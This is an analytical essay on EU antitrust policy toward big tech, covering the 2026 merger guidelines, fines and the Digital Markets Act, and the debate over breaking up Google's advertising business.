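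### The new merger guidelines

The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, replacing those of 2004 and 2008, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They apply to mergers notified from January 2027. The main changes do not include reversing the burden of proof. The draft published in April still required the Commission to prove harm and the companies to prove benefits, through what was now called a "theory of benefit".

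Several groups had asked for more. Open Markets Institute's *European Merger Guidelines* proposed a presumption that acquisitions by dominant firms are illegal, and possibly a ban on acquisitions by "super-dominant" firms. BEUC pointed out that the draft had presumptions in favour of some mergers, notably those with a combined market share below 25%, but none against. By contrast, American guidelines since 2023 have presumed a merger unlawful if it gives the companies more than 30% of a market and raises concentration more than slightly. The Balanced Economy Project's *BEP calls for the EC to revistalise its assessment of mergers* urged scepticism about promised efficiencies, but Shaxson had stepped back before the Commission began consulting on the guidelines in May 2025.

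Business groups pushed the other way. ERT (2026), which represents the heads of large European companies, wanted harms and benefits held to the same standard of evidence. It complained that officials always find a reason to dispute the companies' economic studies, almost the opposite of Valletti's complaint that the studies overwhelm officials. *Theory of Benefit or Theory of Burden*, an article on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, even proposed reversing the burden in the companies' favour by presuming that certain mergers in innovative industries bring benefits.

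Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the final guidelines as a way to help European companies become "global champions". According to Crofts and Hirst's *Ribera to ease path for EU mergers to take on global monopolies* (2026), Ribera had said in March that companies facing a "global monopoly" might find it easier to achieve "positive scale". But at the launch she insisted that promises were not enough and that benefits must be verifiable and reach consumers in Europe, Europa Press reported in *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026).

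The guidelines are tougher in other respects. They cover "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a possible competitor to shut down its product. The April draft also let the Commission object when a dominant company would entrench its position by acquiring data or other assets, the theory it had used against Booking. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected stricter reviews of companies with entrenched power, easier ones for some deals that improve competitiveness, and little change overall. When the firm wrote in May, the General Court had yet to rule on Booking's appeal, which could still weaken the theory.

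A new "innovation shield" protects some purchases of start-ups and research projects from objections. The draft version did not cover gatekeepers, according to Foo's *EU overhauls merger rules amid calls for European champions* (2026) and Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026). But BEUC thought gatekeepers could still use it under stricter conditions, and asked the Commission to exclude them completely.

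The Commission has moved a little toward easier approval for European firms seeking scale and has given itself better arguments against dominant buyers. It has not adopted Valletti's proposal. If Google tried to buy Fitbit under the April draft, officials could argue more directly that the health data would entrench Google's power in advertising. They would still have to prove it, and Google would have more room to argue that the purchase was good for consumers.

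## Fines, the Digital Markets Act and breakups

By Shaxson's count, the Commission fined Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft about $10 billion in the decade to early 2025, or $1 billion a year. He compares that with the companies' combined annual sales of roughly $1.6 trillion and calls the fines "a rounding error", worth less than 0.1% of sales.

Shaxson's arithmetic is correct, and the fines equal 0.06% of sales. The method slightly favors his argument, because he compares average fines over ten years with sales near the end of the period, when the companies were about three times as large as at the start. Their sales from 2015 to 2024 totaled roughly $11 trillion, which raises the figure to 0.09%.

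The total also depends on which fines the courts uphold. Google owed most of the money, and its three fines under Vestager exceeded €8 billion, according to The Capitol Forum's *Exclusive Interview with Former European Commissioner for Competition Margrethe Vestager*. In September 2024 the General Court annulled one of them, a €1.49 billion fine over contracts that kept rivals' search advertisements off other websites. Shaxson's $10 billion fits the record best if that fine is excluded, but it may be reinstated. In November 2026 Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded that the General Court was wrong to insist on checking Google's contracts one by one, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*. Even if the Court of Justice agrees with her, the fine will have to be reduced.

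### What to measure a fine against

The Commission's guidelines base fines on European sales of the product concerned rather than worldwide sales, which include items unrelated to an abuse in Europe, such as Amazon's groceries and iPhones sold in Ohio. Officials take up to 30% of a year's sales, multiply it by the number of years the abuse lasted, and can add 15% to 25% of a year's sales as a deterrent. A ten-year abuse involving a product with sales of €500 million a year could therefore bring a fine of more than €1.5 billion.

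A fine can thus be several times a product's annual sales and still be minor for the company that owns it. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising software. The Commission based its calculation on the European turnover of Google's ad exchange, according to its *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025). The fine was about 0.9% of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, against a legal maximum of 10%, and equal to less than two weeks of Alphabet's profit.

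Whether a fine deters a company depends partly on how much the company gained from the abuse. Suppose a company earns an extra €500 million a year for ten years by favouring its own product, and expects a 50% chance of a fine. It gains €5 billion whether or not it is fined, so only a fine above €10 billion would make the abuse unprofitable on average. Shaxson doesn't estimate what the companies gained, so his percentage doesn't show that the fines were too low. But Vestager had come to doubt fines too, telling EU lawmakers shortly before her second term began in 2019 that they were "not doing the trick", Pop reported in the *Wall Street Journal*.

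The Commission has fined the companies at a faster rate since Shaxson wrote. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, Google €2.95 billion that September, and Google another €890 million in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). These fines amount to nearly $3 billion a year, or about 0.14% of the five companies' current sales. That is more than Shaxson's figure of 0.1%, but his point that the fines are small relative to the companies' sales still holds.

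### How the Digital Markets Act works

All of those fines except the one over advertising software came under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes two tests. It must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a service such as a search engine or app store with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Companies can try to rebut the presumption. CSIS's *Guarding the Gates* counts seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) with 23 services between them.

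The obligations apply six months after designation. Axios' *EU hopes for "compliance" with new tech rules rather than breakups* lists the main ones. Gatekeepers have to ask users' permission to share their data, let them choose default apps, share data with smaller companies, and make their messaging apps work with smaller competitors' apps. They also must not favour their own services.

The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) shows how an investigation runs. The Commission designated Alphabet as a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the company had to comply from 7 March 2024. That day it filed a report on how it had complied. The Commission was not convinced and opened proceedings on 25 March. It then sent four sets of questions and, a year later, its preliminary findings. Alphabet meanwhile filed a second report confirming that it had changed nothing further. In July 2026 the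 Commission decided that Google Search still favoured Alphabet's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

The case took 28 months, more than twice the DMA's 12-month target. But the Commission took more than six years to decide its Article 102 case about Google's shopping results. Under the DMA, officials do not have to define a market, prove dominance or model the effect on prices, and a gatekeeper cannot defend a breach as efficient. The law therefore removes much of the consultants' work that Shaxson complains about. For the largest platforms, it is Europe's biggest step away from the more economic approach.

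Shaxson appears to have written little about the DMA, which his 2025 article does not mention. In 2021 The Counterbalance relayed an open letter in which more than 30 civil society groups criticised the Commission's draft. They said it left power with a few gatekeepers, focused on the platforms' business customers and nearly ignored ordinary users. The complaint about users fits the final law less well. Meta, for instance, was fined €200 million for making people either accept personalised advertising or pay a subscription.

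### What the DMA has achieved

In March 2024 the Commission announced five formal DMA investigations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Union*. Four ended in fines totalling €1.59 billion, one each for Apple and Meta and two for Google. The Commission closed the fifth after Apple made it easier for iPhone users to choose another browser. In July 2026 it also ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone software to rival AI services, Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported.

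These orders may matter more than the fines. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the search fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. The law allows fines of up to 10%, or 20% for a repeated offence, and daily penalties if a company still does not comply. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) called the benefits for users "unclear" and pointed to features that had reached Europeans late.

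The DMA also allows for breakups. If the Commission finds a gatekeeper in breach three times within eight years, it can investigate whether the breaches are systematic. If they are, and the gatekeeper has kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can order structural remedies or temporarily ban some acquisitions. Google now has two such findings, for Search and for its Play app store, so one more would allow the Commission to open that investigation.

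### Google on both sides of the auction

Shaxson's call for breakups rests mainly on Google's advertising business, which grew out of its purchase of DoubleClick. When someone opens a news site, the site's ad server looks for the best-paying advertisement while the page loads. Other software places bids for advertisers, and an exchange runs the auction. Google provides all three: DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP) for websites, Google Ads and DV360 for advertisers, and an exchange called AdX.

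In June 2023 Vestager accused Google of using its ad-buying and ad-selling software to favour its own ad exchange, AdX. In her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the Statement of Objections*, she compared the auction to one in which AdX could open its rivals' sealed envelopes before bidding. If the best rival bid was €2.00, AdX could win with €2.01 even if it would have offered €2.50 without looking, and the website would lose 49 cents. She also said that Google Ads had sent its bids only, or almost only, to AdX, which made AdX hard for websites to avoid.

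Shaxson says this position lets Google keep 35% of what advertisers spend, by its own estimate, and pass the rest to websites, while brokers on the New York Stock Exchange typically charge 1% to 2%. The 35% is striking, but stockbroking is a poor comparison. A share trade may be worth thousands of dollars, so a small percentage covers the cost of handling it, whereas an advertiser often pays less than a cent to show an advertisement once. The fees charged by rival advertising exchanges would be a better benchmark.

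He also wrongly writes that the Commission launched the case in 2024, when it opened proceedings in June 2021. In June 2023 it reached the preliminary view that only "mandatory divestment" of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2023). So the Commission had been openly considering a breakup for well over a year when Shaxson presented the idea as a sign of a new mood. It had never gone that far in its earlier Google cases, as Bruegel's *European Commission antitrust case targets Google’s dominance of online ad-space buying* pointed out.

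In its final decision of September 2025, the Commission confirmed the abuses, which it dated back to at least 2014, but did not order a sale. Google had 60 days to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest. In November it offered to let websites set different minimum prices for different bidders and to make its tools work better with competitors' tools. It rejected a breakup and said it would appeal.

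Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) reported that the Commission gave itself more time in March 2026 to study the plan and has set no date for a decision. In October, the campaign group Check My Ads still did not expect a decision soon, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

### The American ruling

The US Justice Department won a similar case in April 2025 and asked the court to make Google sell AdX and later give up DFP. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026, writing that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed". *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) examines the ruling.

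Brinkema instead ordered Google to connect its tools to rival exchanges, let websites take their data to other ad servers, and stop favouring its own exchange when it bids for advertisers. Google may not resume looking at other bids before placing its own. It must also drop a rule that stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

Her reasons are the best available case for behavioural remedies. She thought a split would be very complex and that sharing data and connecting systems could achieve the same result. She also worried that nobody had committed to buying AdX and that AI might soon disrupt advertising on websites. Montoya (2026) replied in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* that interested buyers had testified but could not commit before examining the business. Montoya also objected that the order lasts only six years, not the fifteen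 the government had requested, and leaves out DV360, the tool large advertisers use.

The ruling makes a European breakup harder. EU law generally favours a behavioural remedy over a breakup if it would work equally well, and Google can now point to a detailed order that an American judge considered sufficient. The Commission can answer that its case is wider. It found Google dominant in software for advertisers as well as websites, while the American court rejected the government's claim about software for advertisers. A remedy that leaves out DV360 does not cover everything the Commission found illegal.

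A Europe-only sale might also be difficult, because the same software runs worldwide. Axios wrote that the EU probably lacked the power to break up an American company on its own. Shaxson takes the blocked GE/Honeywell merger as proof that the EU has this power, but there the Commission only had to keep two companies apart, which is much easier than separating software that one company has run as a single system for years.

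### Conduct rules or a sale

Vestager argued that Google would evade a conduct order because, whenever the industry detected one of its practices, Google changed it just enough to hide it. A ban, she said, would let the practice continue "under a different disguise". She suggested that Google could sell DFP and AdX and keep its tools for advertisers, which would remove the conflict of interest and the reason to cheat.

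The history of Google's shopping results supports her. In 2017 the Commission ordered Google to treat competing price-comparison services equally, and left it to choose how. Nine years later the Commission found, under the DMA, that Google was still favouring its own service. The case shows that a company can argue for years about what equal treatment means, though the later finding does not prove that Google broke the 2017 order, because the DMA's rule is stricter.

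Breakups have serious problems too. AdX would still be the largest exchange right after a sale, so the new owner could charge high fees unless rivals grew. A buyer that already sold advertising would bring its own conflicts of interest. Google would probably fight the order in court for years, and advertisers and websites would have to pay for the changeover. Shaxson also complains that the auctions broadcast people's health problems, debts and politics to anyone who pays, and a sale would not stop that. He accepts that breakups need to be combined with privacy rules, tax measures and bans on discrimination.

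Even so, a sale looks more justified here than in most cases. Google acts for buyers and sellers in an auction it also runs, outsiders can barely see what happens inside, and the Commission says the abuse has lasted for more than a decade. If the American order brings rival exchanges more business and lowers fees within two or three years, the Commission's argument for a sale will be much weaker.

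### X, Meta and a choice of algorithms

After Google, Shaxson would turn to X and Meta. For X and TikTok, he suggests separating the algorithms, which decide what people see, from the platform that hosts posts. One company would store the accounts and posts, while several others would offer competing algorithms to rank the posts. Elon Musk could then own the hosting business without controlling what X's users read, and a government could shut down a harmful algorithm without closing the whole network.

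Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets users choose feeds built by outsiders, so the idea is technically possible. Shaxson does not explain who would pay for the competing algorithms or how much personal data their makers would receive. Most people would probably keep whichever algorithm they were given, as they do with browsers and search engines, so the choice of default would also need rules.

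The legal route is also unclear. The Commission decided in October 2024 that X was not an important enough gateway to be a gatekeeper, so the DMA does not apply to it. Article 102 would require proof that X is dominant. Meta is a gatekeeper and a more plausible target, but in November 2025 an American judge rejected the US government's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, finding that the government had not proved the company still had a monopoly. Shaxson's main concern is the political influence of the companies' owners, and neither the DMA nor Article 102 treats that as a reason for a breakup.

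### Vestager and Ribera

Shaxson's 2025 article names neither commissioner. He criticises Europe's regulators as a group for being "in the thrall of a rather sleazy antitrust establishment".

Vestager moved toward breakups late in her tenure. In April 2022 she told Axios that she hoped never to use them, because they take a long time and she preferred companies to comply. Fourteen months later she proposed one for Google. When she left office she called her tenure only "partly successful" and wished she had pushed for tougher structural changes as well as fines, according to The Irish Times' *Margrethe Vestager, the world’s pioneering tech cop, is making her exit* (2024).

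Valletti, Margrethe Vestager's former chief economist, told Shaxson in 2021 that her second term "hasn't started with the same energy" as the first. He said this less than two years into the term, before the EU adopted the DMA or the Commission sent Google its objections over advertising. These were arguably her most ambitious steps, so his remark is a poor guide to the whole term. But his assessment in 2024 was hardly more favorable. Although he praised her commitment, he said they had changed the system "only at the margins".

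In November 2024, the month Shaxson stepped back, the Balanced Economy Project co-signed a submission asking Vestager and Ribera for "the mandatory divestment" of Google's advertising-technology businesses. The Balanced Economy Project's *Civil society submission to the European Commission on breaking up Google* muddled the request by also urging them to break up Google's "search monopoly", although the case was not about search. Three months later, Shaxson called under his own name for the advertising business to be broken up.

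Ribera has since fined Google over that business and promised that the Commission would "not hesitate to impose strong remedies" if Google made no serious proposal. More than a year later, the Commission has neither accepted Google's plan nor ordered a sale. President Trump called the fine discriminatory and threatened retaliation, and Ava Lee of the campaign group People vs Big Tech told Euractiv that fear of American tariffs explains the delay. The Commission says it needs time to analyse the plan and that its case is independent of the American one.

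Ribera's record doesn't fully support Lee. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google another €890 million despite the risk of angering the United States (Digital Journal, *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury*, 2026). But Google can pay that from a few days' profit, and a forced sale would provoke a much bigger fight with the company and the American government.
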